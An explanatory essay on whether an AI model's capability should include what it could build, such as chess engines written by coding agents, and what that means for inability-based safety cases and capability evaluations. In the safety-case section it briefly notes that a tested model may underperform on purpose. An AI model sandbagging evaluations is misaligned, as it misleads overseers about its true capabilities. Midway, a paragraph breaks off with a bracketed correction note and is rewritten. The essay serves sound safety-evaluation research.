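# Defining AI capability to include what a model could build within limited resources

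## What it means to say that an AI model cannot do something

In AI safety, a model is a trained neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that turns an input such as a passage of text into an output. Its capabilities are the tasks it can carry out. Developers and governments rely on claims about capabilities when deciding whether a model is safe to train or release. Many of these claims are that a model cannot do something, such as design a pathogen or break into a well-defended network. But a model that fails at a task may still be able to write a program that succeeds at it, or train a second model that does. Whether the statement "this model cannot do X" rules that out depends on how "capability" is defined, and so does the statement's value as evidence of safety.

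Chess is a concrete example because people have tested language models both on playing the game and on writing programs that play it.

### Models as players and as builders

Elo ratings measure chess players' strength from their game results, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. Against an opponent rated S, a player rated R has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means winning roughly two games in three, and a lead of 400 about ten in eleven, as Acher and Jézéquel explain in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026). They also warn that ratings depend on the pool of players, so an 1800 from a league of chess programs is not equivalent to an 1800 from human tournaments. This caution applies to every rating below.

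Most language models have played chess badly. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that picks its legal moves at random. On each turn a model could ask to see the board, ask for the list of legal moves, or move. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won 0.7 per cent of their games on average and forfeited 71.9 per cent by breaking the instructions, for instance by running out of attempts to name a valid action. Reasoning models won 45.4 per cent. A few of the best models then played against a chess engine (a program that plays chess) of adjustable strength. The strongest, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, was rated 758 Elo, slightly better than an average player and far below a master. *ChessArena* (2026) reports a similar result for 13 models, none of which beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays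 at the level of a human amateur.

That description no longer fits the newest models. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which estimates ratings on the scale of the chess website Lichess, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996, and twenty of its language model entries are now rated above Maia-1100. These ratings come from small samples, with 13 games for Gemini 4 Carbon (a 95 per cent interval of 2038 to 2449) and 61 for Astra. The leaderboard also puts o3 at 1334, nearly 600 points above its *LLM Chess* figure, which shows how much a rating can change with different opponents and test conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is rated 2178 or 2037 there, depending on its reasoning setting, and 1869 on a different leaderboard listed in Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

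Models reached a high standard earlier as builders of chess engines. Between February and April 2026, Mathieu Acher, a software researcher at the University of Rennes, prompted two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write chess engines from scratch. Acher and Jézéquel report that this produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. They had every engine play the same panel of opponents at the same time control, so the ratings are comparable. The strongest engines, all written in mainstream compiled languages, were rated between 1900 and 2100. These matches were an important check because the tools overestimated their engines' strength by 200 to 1100 points.

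The models that wrote those engines included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting is rated 1148 when it picks the moves itself, and Opus 4.6 is rated 1174, though from only five games. The eng​ines' ratings are on a different scale, but if the scales matched, the Elo formula would give GPT-5.4 about one point in every 77 games against a 1900-rated engine. That ratio is only a rough indication, but the gap is wide. Chessdom's *The LLMs revolution has arrived in chess?* also describes models writing engines that play better than they do. It reports that engines written entirely by prompting a model have become strong enough for TCEC, the leading championship for chess programs, and will force a change in its rules.

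A language model can write a chess engine that plays better than the model does, just as human programmers have been losing to their own chess programs for decades. An engine lists the legal moves, follows each several moves deep, scores the resulting positions with a formula, and picks the line with the best score. A model that knows this method can write the program, but carrying it out takes a processor and a great many repetitions, which the model doesn't have when it chooses moves one at a time.

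### What the builder was given

GPT-5.4 can't play chess well if it is only asked for moves, but one may say that it can if it is allowed to write an engine first. Anyone who says so will also have to say what else went into the engine, which differs a good deal among the known cases.

To keep his own contribution small, Acher allowed himself to install missing software, pass on error messages and ask for a stronger engine, but not to name an algorithm or a data structure. An audit of 374 follow-up prompts found no breach of this rule. The tools could still use public reference figures to check that a program generated legal moves correctly, and could test their engines against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines in the world. Acher set no common limit on spending. A typical first version in a mainstream language took a handful of prompts and $2 to $30 at a standard price for the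 text processed, while engines in the harder languages took 25 to 50 prompts and $60 to $480.

A much stronger engine came from a much more involved human. In June 2026 a hobbyist, Dylan Hogarth, released Sable 1.6, an engine that he announced on the TalkChess forum and put at about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. A second forum member ran it in a tournament and got roughly the same figure after a crude correction for scale. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code in about a week. Hogarth made the design decisions, and he used his home computer, with a single consumer graphics card, to generate millions of moves' worth of

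—

[Correction: I am breaking off the paragraph above because its "millions of moves" figure has no source. This version replaces it.]

In June 2026 a hobbyist, Hogarth, released a much stronger engine, Sable, built with much more human involvement. He put it at about 3200 on the scale of CCRL, a rating list for chess programs. Hogarth writes in *Sable 1.6* that Anthropic's Claude wrote the code in about a week, while he made the design decisions and ran the training on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. The engine scores positions with a small neural network trained on games it played against itself. A second forum member ran Sable in a tournament and got roughly the same rating after a crude correction for scale. Another, Uri Blass, asked which techniques Claude had suggested and which had come from Hogarth. The rating is weaker evidence of what Claude can do if more of them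 came from Hogarth.

Other builders used existing parts. In the forum thread *Rexigon chess*, which silentshark started, Srdja Matovic put an engine built with Claude 3.5 at 2400 on the CCRL scale, but would not add it to another thread because it used an existing evaluation formula, PeSTO, instead of its own. Early drafts of one of Acher's engines relied even more on existing code, quietly calling a ready-made chess library to do the chess work, which Acher and Jézéquel count as cheating. In the extreme case, an agent downloads Stockfish and then plays better than everything described so far, but a person could do the same without an agent.

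### Terms for the distinction

A model's direct capability is what it can do when someone prompts it, without first making a new tool or model. Its constructive capability also includes what the software or models it builds can do. A resource budget sets how much compute (processing power), data, human labour and time can go into the building, and what the model can access. Hogarth's budget was roughly one person, one week and one home computer.

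Even direct capability depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The board and move-list functions in *LLM Chess* are a simple example. An agent is a model with scaffolding that lets it carry out many steps toward a goal. In agents such as Claude Code and Codex, the model plans, runs a command or edits a file, looks at the result and plans again.

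Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. When elicitation is poor, a model can appear unable to do something it can do. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview is rated 1963 at its high reasoning setting (51 games) and 623 at medium (34 games). A related problem affected Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), which asks models for the single best move in a position. An outside audit found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budget (the amount of text they may generate) without submitting a move, and it recommended reporting those cases separately from wrong answers. Epoch AI then changed its scaffolding to demand a final answer when the budget runs out.

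### Why the distinction matters for safety

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and with what resources. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Some safety cases rest on an inability claim, the claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous task.

Suppose a harm requires someone to accomplish task X, and evaluators try hard to get a model to do X, but it fails. The developer concludes that the model does not bring the harm closer, and so can release it without proving that its safeguards would stop a determined user. This argument is attractive because failure at a well-designed test is easier to show than the reliability of a safeguard. But testing what the model does itself does not directly measure what people can accomplish with it.

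A model may be unable to do something itself but able to build, in an afternoon, a program that can. Suppose, as an artificial example, that a program playing chess at a 1900 rating were dangerous. In the spring of 2026, an evaluator could have asked GPT-5.4 for moves, found it far too weak, and correctly reported that the model could not play at that level. Meanwhile, Acher was using agents built on models of the same generation to produce engines of that strength. Of his from-scratch engines in C, C++, Java and Rust, none with a known cost came to more than about $114.

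Chess results probably overstate how well models could build tools in other fields. Someone building a chess program can use old, well-documented methods, check the program's move generation against exact published counts, and measure its strength over thousands of harmless games. Someone building a tool for a dangerous laboratory procedure would have no test as easy and exact. The chess results show that the gap between direct and constructive capability can be large, but they do not show how large it is in other fields.

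### Three views

The narrowest view is that a capability claim covers only what the tested model does itself, with whatever scaffolding and elicitation the test supplies. The widest view counts anything the model could ever build. An intermediate view is that a claim should name a resource budget and cover whatever the model could build within it.

The choice matters little if the things models build rarely outperform the models themselves, so the first thing to find out is how large that gap is outside chess. It is also unclear whether a budget can be expressed as a single sum of money, since it would have to put a price on both Hogarth's judgement and his graphics card. Stockfish is free to download, and someone has to decide whether open models, public data and existing tools should also count as free. The resources might belong to a human user or to an AI system acting on its own account,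 and realistic limits for one may be wrong for the other. Showing that a model can't build an engine is harder still, because even repeated failures don't rule out the success that would prove it can. It therefore remains open whether anyone can set an upper limit on what a model could build, and which resource limits a threat model should specify.

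## The view that capability is what the tested model does itself

Researchers often define a model's capabilities by its results on tests. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour. A model has the capability if its average score over many questions and prompt wordings is significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, so failing one item, perhaps because the question is ambiguous, doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. Both definitions refer only to a model, its inputs and its scores, so they don't cover a program that the model writes to do the task.

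On the narrow view, a capability claim covers only direct capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a detailed account of capability that a defender of this view can build on.

### What counts as trying

Their central idea is that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't want to assume that models have intentions. They only need to tell attempts at X from other outputs, which they try to do by looking at how the output changes when the question changes.

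Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the user asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever comes next. It would then also answer 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding, and its correct answer for 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

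The same distinction applies to failures. A model that refuses to write hate speech hasn't tried to write it, so the refusal doesn't show that the model can't. Harding and Sharadin think that training on human ratings of a model's outputs mostly makes the model attempt harmful tasks less often, while it still succeeds about as often as before when it tries.

Their full definition is that a model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, its attempts at X reliably succeed across a suitable range of questions. Background conditions are everything in the test except the model and the questions, such as the wording of the prompt. An evaluator runs the questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and checks how often the rest succeed. If few attempts remain, the result is weak evidence for or against the capability.

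This makes inability harder to show than ability, since an evaluator would have to show that no set of conditions would work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. The narrow view still has this problem, but it limits what evaluators have to search.

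### Where the model ends

Anyone testing "the model itself" has to decide what counts as part of it. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, the sampling procedure, which uses the scores to pick the next token, and the scaffolding. They draw the line here because researchers vary these parts when they test a model. In one experiment they cite, changing the tokenizer considerably improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles.

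They regard the choice as largely a convention and propose, as a rule, that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations of a model may count as part of the model. If everyone tests a model with the same tokenizer, little is lost by including the tokenizer. They also think it seems right to treat the result as a new model when scaffolding becomes very complex, for instance by chaining many model calls together.

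The rule keeps most built tools outside the model, because an agent may write a different program in every run and evaluators hold none of them fixed. But the definition of capability alone does not exclude success through a program. Harding and Sharadin list an outside system that runs the model's code as one of the background conditions. If an evaluator provides such a system and accepts a correct answer regardless of what computed it, a model could pass by writing a program that finds the answer. To exclude this, a defender of the narrow view must add a rule about what counts as the model's own success.

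Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, produces a second model. They see only a difference of degree between tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. But they concede that if someone can get a model to do X with very little further training, compared with the compute that went into the original, this is indirect evidence that the original could already do X. They suggest that the compute needed for tuning might measure how hard a capability is to elicit, but they don't say how much is too much.

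This concession about tuning is hard to extend to tools. A little tuning may bring out something the parameters already encode, but a chess engine's search through millions of positions is not encoded in the model that wrote the engine. The narrow view therefore has a principled reason to count what a model can do after a little tuning, but not what it could do with a program it needs only an afternoon to write. That reason may not justify treating the two differently in a safety case, since an attacker can use either.

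### The view in practice: the 2024 cyber template

In 2024 most safety arguments for AI models were inability arguments, stated or implied. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one. In November 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues filled in the steps of such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

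They started from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divided attacks into conventional and novel ones. For novel attacks, which nobody can list in advance, they relied on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. For conventional attacks they proposed a series of tests, in four steps:

1. **Risk models.** The developer describes who might attack what, and how. In the worked example, a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim to be defended is that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.
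2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer picks tasks that are safe to run and that predict success in the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Experiments with people, or expert estimates, show how well each type of attacker would do without the model.
3. **Evaluation settings.** People may attempt the tasks with the model's help, or an agent may attempt them alone or with hints from an evaluator.
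4. **Results.** The developer shows that scores stay below the threshold, and that the evaluators tried hard enough to get the model's best performance.

The template's last step required more than a simple test of the model. To account for the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues expected evaluators to improve prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding and fine-tune the model, continuing until further work brought little gain. In Harding and Sharadin's view, an evaluator who fine-tunes the model is testing a different model, but the template includes such tests because attackers could fine-tune it too.

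In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a web page that accompanied the paper, the AI Security Institute called the argument a good one for systems with low enough capabilities. But it warned that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors matter more there. The tasks may not represent the real attack well, the threshold may be too high, or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

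Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how doubt accumulates across a fragment of the template with seven parts, all of which have to hold. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each, so 95 per cent overall requires about 99.3 per cent in every part (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach that much confidence in claims that depend on uncertain future events. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim might ease the requirement, but the full template has many more than seven parts.

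Inability arguments still appear in the literature. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives as an example the claim that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". For the newest models, however, the case for release can no longer rest on an inability to carry out serious cyberattacks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, the level above the "High" rating it had given earlier models. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the critical rating, which means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026)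 pointed to strengthened protections against harmful cyber use.

Developers can still make inability claims for weaker models and for other harms. The AI Security Institute expected that even arguments based on safeguards would usually depend on some claim about what a system can't do.

### Why test models and tools separately

Tests of direct capability are relatively easy to repeat, because a second laboratory using the same parameters, questions and background conditions should get roughly the same score. If the test also covers whatever the model might build, the result depends on which tool the model happened to write and how much help it had. Even direct tests are not perfectly repeatable, because companies often hide the scaffolding around their commercial models, as Harding and Sharadin complain.

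The narrow view also makes it easier to compare models. In Harding and Sharadin's account, evaluators should test each model under the conditions in which it does best instead of giving every model the same prompt, since a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. They should also count only genuine attempts, which rules out prompts that contain the answer. This is already a lot of work, and comparing what two models could build would require evaluators to search for each model's best building project as well.

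A third advantage is that once a program exists, an evaluator can test it directly and learn more about it than from any test of its author. Acher tested his chess engines this way. A program's dangers are also the same whether a person, a model or both wrote it. Harding and Sharadin don't discuss built tools, but they treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, which suggests that a built tool should also get its own test.

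Separate results are also more useful to anyone who has to reduce the risk. Suppose a model can't find a kind of software flaw itself, but can write a scanner that finds it after two days of work on a rented server. Someone who knows both facts can consider restricting the server, the scanner or the model. Reporting only that the model "can find the flaw" would hide the first two options.

### Tools that nobody tests

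All this assumes that somebody tests the tool, which is realistic for a commercial product or a published model but much less so for a program that a user builds at home. The developer tested the model before the program existed, and only the user has a copy of the program. If the user means harm, nobody else may learn of the program until it has done damage.

The objection undermines the inference from inability to safe release, though not the narrow definition itself, because a safety case has to cover what people do with a model after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that in established safety engineering a safety case is a document for a system's whole life, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Harding and Sharadin themselves separate what a model can do from what its users can do with it. They note that a model might be unable to create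 malware while inexperienced programmers can use it to create malware. They leave the relation between the two claims to another paper, but an argument that a model is safe to release because of what it cannot do depends on that relation.

Tool-building also weakens an inference that saves evaluators much of their work. Goemans and colleagues proposed testing at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, since a model that fails at these will probably fail at harder ones. This works if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models. A model that plays chess badly but writes strong chess engines is an exception, since it fails at the task most people would find easier. Something similar could happen in cybersecurity if a model examined code poorly by hand but wrote good software for examining it.

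Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators can't see every improvement users make to a model, that some users have reasons to hide theirs, and that a state might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software flaws. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that these doubts would prove justified at 62 per cent for hidden improvements and 73 per cent for private data. These figures deserve little weight because they average answers from copies of one small language model, GPT-4o-mini, acting as a panel of experts.

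The template addresses both problems with a safety margin. It sets the threshold low enough that some improvement after release won't make the model dangerous. A margin is a sensible answer to private tools too, but the right size depends on how much more capable the things models build are than the models themselves, and tests of the model alone can't measure that.

### Building during the test

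A defender of the narrow view can reply that modern tests already include some building. An agent in a capture-the-flag exercise can write a script, run it and use the output, and it passes if it finds the flag that way. Goemans and colleagues wanted agent tests partly because a skilled attacker could build an agent around the model, and that agent might achieve more than the attacker would by chatting with the model. The defender can conclude that evaluators don't need a separate concept of constructive capability, because they can give the agent a task and a computer and count whatever it gets done.

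The reply is right about small tools. For many cyber tasks an attacker needs only a short script, and an agent test will detect a model's ability to write one. But the test can miss a model's ability to build larger tools, because it covers only what the agent can build with the time, money and equipment the evaluator happened to allow.

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, and the agent gets two hours and a fresh computer for each. The agent could build a tool that solves any of the tasks in three minutes, but building it would take 20 hours. Because its work doesn't carry over between tasks, the agent never finishes the tool and fails every task, even though the test gives it 80 hours in total. A user who has the same agent spend 20 hours building the tool can then solve all 40 tasks in two more hours. The test results are all correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the model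 can't help anyone with these tasks.

A failed run also doesn't always show that the agent couldn't have built something in the time it had. The agent may have spent the whole run on the task itself and never started on a tool. By Harding and Sharadin's own standard, an evaluator should discard such a run as evidence about whether the model can build, because the agent never tried to. To get that evidence, the evaluator would have to tell the agent to build a tool, or at least check the records for runs in which it tried.

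Longer runs and better equipment would narrow the gap, but someone still has to decide how much time and equipment to allow. In the template, the technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks, and the best-resourced state has up to $1 billion and years. A failure after two hours on one computer is little evidence of what the first attacker could do, and almost no evidence of what the second could. If two laboratories allow their agents different amounts of time and money, both can report that a model "cannot do X" and mean different things.

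## The view that capability includes anything the model could ever build

On the widest view, a model can do X if it could ever build something that does X, however long that takes and whatever it costs. If both laboratories used this definition, they would mean the same thing by "cannot do X". The definition has some appeal in a safety argument because it covers tools that an attacker builds at home. Evaluators would also avoid the awkward job of choosing a cut-off.

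### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the basic distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on the forms that an intellect far beyond ours might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, lists three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. These forms suit different tasks. For example, ten people looking for one fact on the internet would find it only a little sooner than one person, while one person running at ten times the normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time.

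Bostrom says that the three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it is. Indirect reach also includes what a system could do by first creating other systems. Since each form could eventually create the others, all three have the same indirect reach.

Direct reach corresponds closely to direct capability, and indirect reach to constructive capability without a resource budget. But Bostrom was comparing hypothetical systems that are all clever enough to design one another, so his conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a language model, which may not be able to build anything useful.

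*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave building a more central role. Drexler expected AI to take over more and more of AI research and development, and so to produce a growing range of AI "services", including one that develops new services. In his account, general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, which need not change the builder.

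Drexler's account may contain the best argument for the wide view. Drexler thinks that, for computers, the distinction between learning to do something and programming a machine to do it is artificial. People usually make this distinction, because learning changes what is inside the person's head. But a fine-tuned copy of a model and a chess engine the model wrote are both new pieces of software, and it isn't obvious why a capability claim should cover the copy but not the engine.

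Yet Drexler insisted on separating learning from competence, and did not credit a builder with everything it could build. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, he would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate the two, since they can train a system and then release it in a fixed form that learns nothing more. Drexler added that even a perfectly general learning algorithm would only make each particular competence possible, and that limits on time, information and resources rule out competence at everything. A general ability to develop AI systems therefore doesn't imply that any one system has general capabilities.

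In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch made the broader claim that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything that the laws of nature don't forbid. None of these three authors proposed the unlimited notion as a test of whether an AI model is safe. It would be a poor test, because nearly every model would count as capable of nearly every task. There are at least three ways to see this, depending on which resource is unlimited.

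### Unlimited computation

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a two-page paper in Russian, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, on problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Checking a finished colouring only requires going through the links, but finding one may take a very long time. Levin showed that a single method solves every problem of this kind, and that no other method is faster by more than a constant factor, plus a small allowance for the time needed to read the problem.

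The method, now known as universal search, tries all programs in rounds. In round *k*, it runs every program of length *l* ≤ *k* bits for 2^(*k* − *l*) steps and checks any output. Each extra bit of length therefore halves a program's time. If no output passes the check, the next round doubles the time for every program and adds programs one bit longer. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which limits round *k* to 2^*k* steps in total.

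Suppose that some program of length *l* finds the solution in *t* steps, including the check. The search reaches this solution in the first round where 2^(*k* − *l*) is at least *t*. All the rounds through that one take roughly 2^(*l* + 1) × *t* steps in total. The person running the search doesn't need to know which program works, or why. For larger and larger problems of the same kind, *t* grows but *l* stays the same, so the search is slower than the best program by a fixed factor.

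Universal search is easy to write. In *The Levin Translation* (2024), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes asking Anthropic's Claude to translate Levin's paper, which contained no proofs, and then to fill in the proofs. Claude presented its proofs as educated guesses, and its reply included a sketch of universal search only a few lines long. The exponent in the sketch's formula for dividing the running time appears to be the wrong way round, so the sketch probably wouldn't work as printed. But that is a small mistake, and a model that can write a whole chess engine should be able to write such a short program correctly.

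With unlimited computation, any such model "can" do every task whose result a program can check. It can colour any network that has a valid colouring and prove any theorem that has a proof. It can also produce a chess engine rated 1900 on a fixed scale, by testing candidate programs one by one in long matches against opponents of known strength until one scores well enough.

Universal search takes too long to be useful in practice. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) writes that the "catch" is that each wasted bit in the program doubles the time. Suppose the shortest adequate chess engine were only 125 characters long, or 1,000 bits at eight bits per character. Universal search would then need about 2^1001, or 2 × 10^301, times as many steps as the engine itself. A computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need more than 10^283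 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

Levin doubts that the constant factor has to be so enormous. He observes that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Theorem, and he concludes that they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. A search could be much faster if it used a language in which useful programs were very short. Levin believes that brains have such a language built in, but admits this is "just a feeling". No one knows whether any algorithm for these problems is so nearly perfect that no other can outperform it tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of cases.

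If Levin is right about guessing, that is a reason to keep track of the resources a model uses. A language model is useful as a builder because it guesses good programs much sooner than blind search does. If a model writes a working program with probability *q* on each independent attempt, its user will need 1/*q* attempts on average. In Levin's terms, this is like searching for a program only log₂(1/*q*) bits long. For a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts, finding the 1,000-bit engine is like searching for a 4.3-bit program. A much weaker model might succeed once in a trillion attempts, which is like searching for a program of about 40 bits. Under the unlimited view, both models and blind search are equally capable.

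Even a model that could write universal search only by chance would pass if it had unlimited attempts. The standard way of turning a language model's token scores into probabilities gives every token a nonzero probability, so the model would eventually output any given text, including a universal search program or the answer itself. Someone without a model could also copy the method from Levin's paper.

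The one real restriction is that a program has to be able to check the result. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, Hutter went beyond problems of Levin's kind. For large enough inputs, his algorithm is only about five times slower than the fastest program that provably solves the problem, but he concedes that a large fixed amount of computing time at the start "somewhat spoils" its practical use. His method still needs a precise statement of the problem. For a dangerous laboratory procedure, the only convincing check may be to carry it out. A computer can't do that by trying programs, but an unlimited budget would also pay for a laboratory.

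### Unlimited advice

A definition can become trivial even if it allows the model very little computation. Suppose a model counts as able to do X if some prompt leads it to write a program that does X. The prompt could then contain the program, so the model would only have to copy it. Outside help that does not count against the budget is called advice.

Harding and Sharadin dealt with a simple version of this problem by not counting copied answers as attempts. The problem is harder for built tools, because a copied program works as well as an original one. The better reason to ignore the copy is that anyone who had a prompt containing the program would already have the program and wouldn't need the model.

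In the harder version, the prompt exists but nobody has it. Cryptographers have long faced the same difficulty with hash functions. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of *n* bits, which can serve as the text's fingerprint. A collision is a pair of different texts with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist because there are 2^(*n* + 1) − 1 strings of at most *n* bits but only 2^*n* fingerprints.

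Rogaway (2007) explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that every such function therefore has a short, fast program that outputs a collision. The program just prints the two colliding strings, which are written into it. For the widely used function SHA-512, two strings totaling at most 128 bytes are enough. But people can't write the program unless they know the strings. According to *A footnote on collision-resistance*, people who call SHA-512 collision-resistant mean that, as far as anyone can tell, no human knows such a program. Rogaway attributes the security of a hash function to "humanity's inability to find a collision, not the computational complexity of printing one".

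Claims about AI models have the same ambiguity. Suppose a bank's software has an undiscovered flaw that a few hundred lines of code would exploit. Any language model that can copy text would output the exploit if a prompt contained those lines and asked the model to repeat them. The claim that the model cannot produce the exploit is therefore false if it means that no such prompt exists, but it may be true if it means that nobody could find one with a month of effort. The bank needs to know whether the second claim is true, and the answer may change next year, when people know more.

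Cryptographers usually address this problem in theory by replacing the single hash function with a large family of functions, each labelled with a public key. The attacker's program has to be ready before anyone draws a key at random, and it counts as good only if it is likely to find a collision in the function that key selects. A program with one collision written into it will usually fail. AI evaluators do something similar when they test a model on new questions, so that it can't pass by repeating stored answers.

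Fresh questions only partly solve the problem with capability claims, though. A prompt can contain a general method instead of an answer. For example, a prompt that included Stockfish's source code would let a model "build" a program that plays chess well from any position, even if the evaluator chose the positions at random. Some harms also need only one answer. An attacker targeting a particular bank doesn't care whether an exploit would work on a randomly chosen one.

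Rogaway finds keys unsatisfactory for a different reason. The hash functions people actually use don't have them, so he prefers to change what the theorems state. A typical theorem about a protocol that uses a hash function says that if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective collision-finding program exists. For a single fixed function this is trivially true, because such a program exists anyway. Rogaway instead gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a way of finding collisions, so anyone who had the attack could follow the procedure to find an actual collision.

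His first example is digital signatures. Many schemes sign the fingerprint of a message instead of the message itself. Suppose an attacker forges a signature on a message that the key's owner never signed. If that message has the same fingerprint as one the owner did sign, the attacker has found a collision. If it has a new fingerprint, the attacker has broken the underlying signature scheme. So someone who trusts that scheme and believes that nobody can find collisions has good reason to believe that nobody can forge signatures.

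Rogaway also allows for attackers who have a means of attack without knowing how it works, such as a sealed device or a very large program. The user of a language model is in much the same position, since they don't need to understand an exploit, or even to have seen it, as long as their model reliably produces it. To assess an inability claim, one should therefore ask which means people have or could find, and what they would need to do with them to accomplish X. One way to do this, which the intermediate view allows, is to count the work of finding a prompt against the resource budget.

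### Unlimited money

An agent with enough money can hire people. If someone asks it for a very strong chess engine, it can hire an experienced engine programmer and pass on the request. The agent will then have built an engine in roughly the way a client builds a house. The same goes for any task that some group of people is able and willing to do for pay.

Universal search requires an impractical amount of computation, but hiring people often takes only an ordinary sum of money. The best-resourced attacker in Goemans and colleagues' template, a state with up to $1 billion and several years, could employ a large staff of security experts. If an agent with the same budget broke into a well-defended network, the break-in alone would be very weak evidence of the agent's own ability, because the experts might have done all the work. A state with no AI model could have bought the same break-in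 with that money, so it matters to compare the result with a no-model baseline.

Managing experts is itself a skill, and a model would be impressive if it could find the right people, explain the task, notice bad work and keep the project going unaided. But a model with an unlimited budget could also pay for a manager, and for a recruitment firm to find the manager, so it would only have to make a request and a payment.

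It also matters little whether human help is paid for. Hogarth made the design decisions for his engine Sable without charging Claude. If Claude had paid him, the engine would be no better evidence of what Claude can do.

Money can pay for years of research or for more computers, though it can't directly buy what nobody yet knows how to do. It can also buy existing tools, private data, and advice that nobody would give away for free, but some experts would refuse to take part in a crime.

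### Having an ability and being able to acquire it

A distinction in Aristotle's *On the Soul* helps to explain where this view goes wrong. Aristotle contrasts a person who could learn grammar, simply because human beings can learn such things, with a person who has learned it and can use it at will. Both are in some sense potential users of grammar, but only the second can correct a text now.

The philosopher Barbara Vetter calls the learner's kind of potential an iterated potentiality, which is a potentiality to acquire a further potentiality. Someone who speaks no Finnish may have the potentiality to learn it, and so to acquire the potentiality to speak it. The chain can be longer. A person might be able to earn the money for a course on how to study languages, which would allow them to learn Finnish.

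In *Potentiality* (2015), Vetter uses such chains to define possibility in the broadest, metaphysical sense. On her definition, something is possible if anything has, had or will have an iterated potentiality for it. Counting chains of any length is reasonable in a theory of what could happen at all. But someone who wants to know what one particular model can do needs a notion that excludes most of these chains, and the unlimited view excludes none that begin with the model.

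A model that builds a tool also differs from a person who learns a language, because the model need not change. GPT-5.4 plays chess no better after writing a chess engine than before. The engine is more like a phrasebook than a knowledge of Finnish, and if the user takes it away, nothing remains of the ability. An agent that keeps the engine and consults it at every move does play better, but then the ability belongs to the agent and the engine together. Drexler's separation of learning from competence leads to the same result, since the competence belongs to the system that somebody has built.

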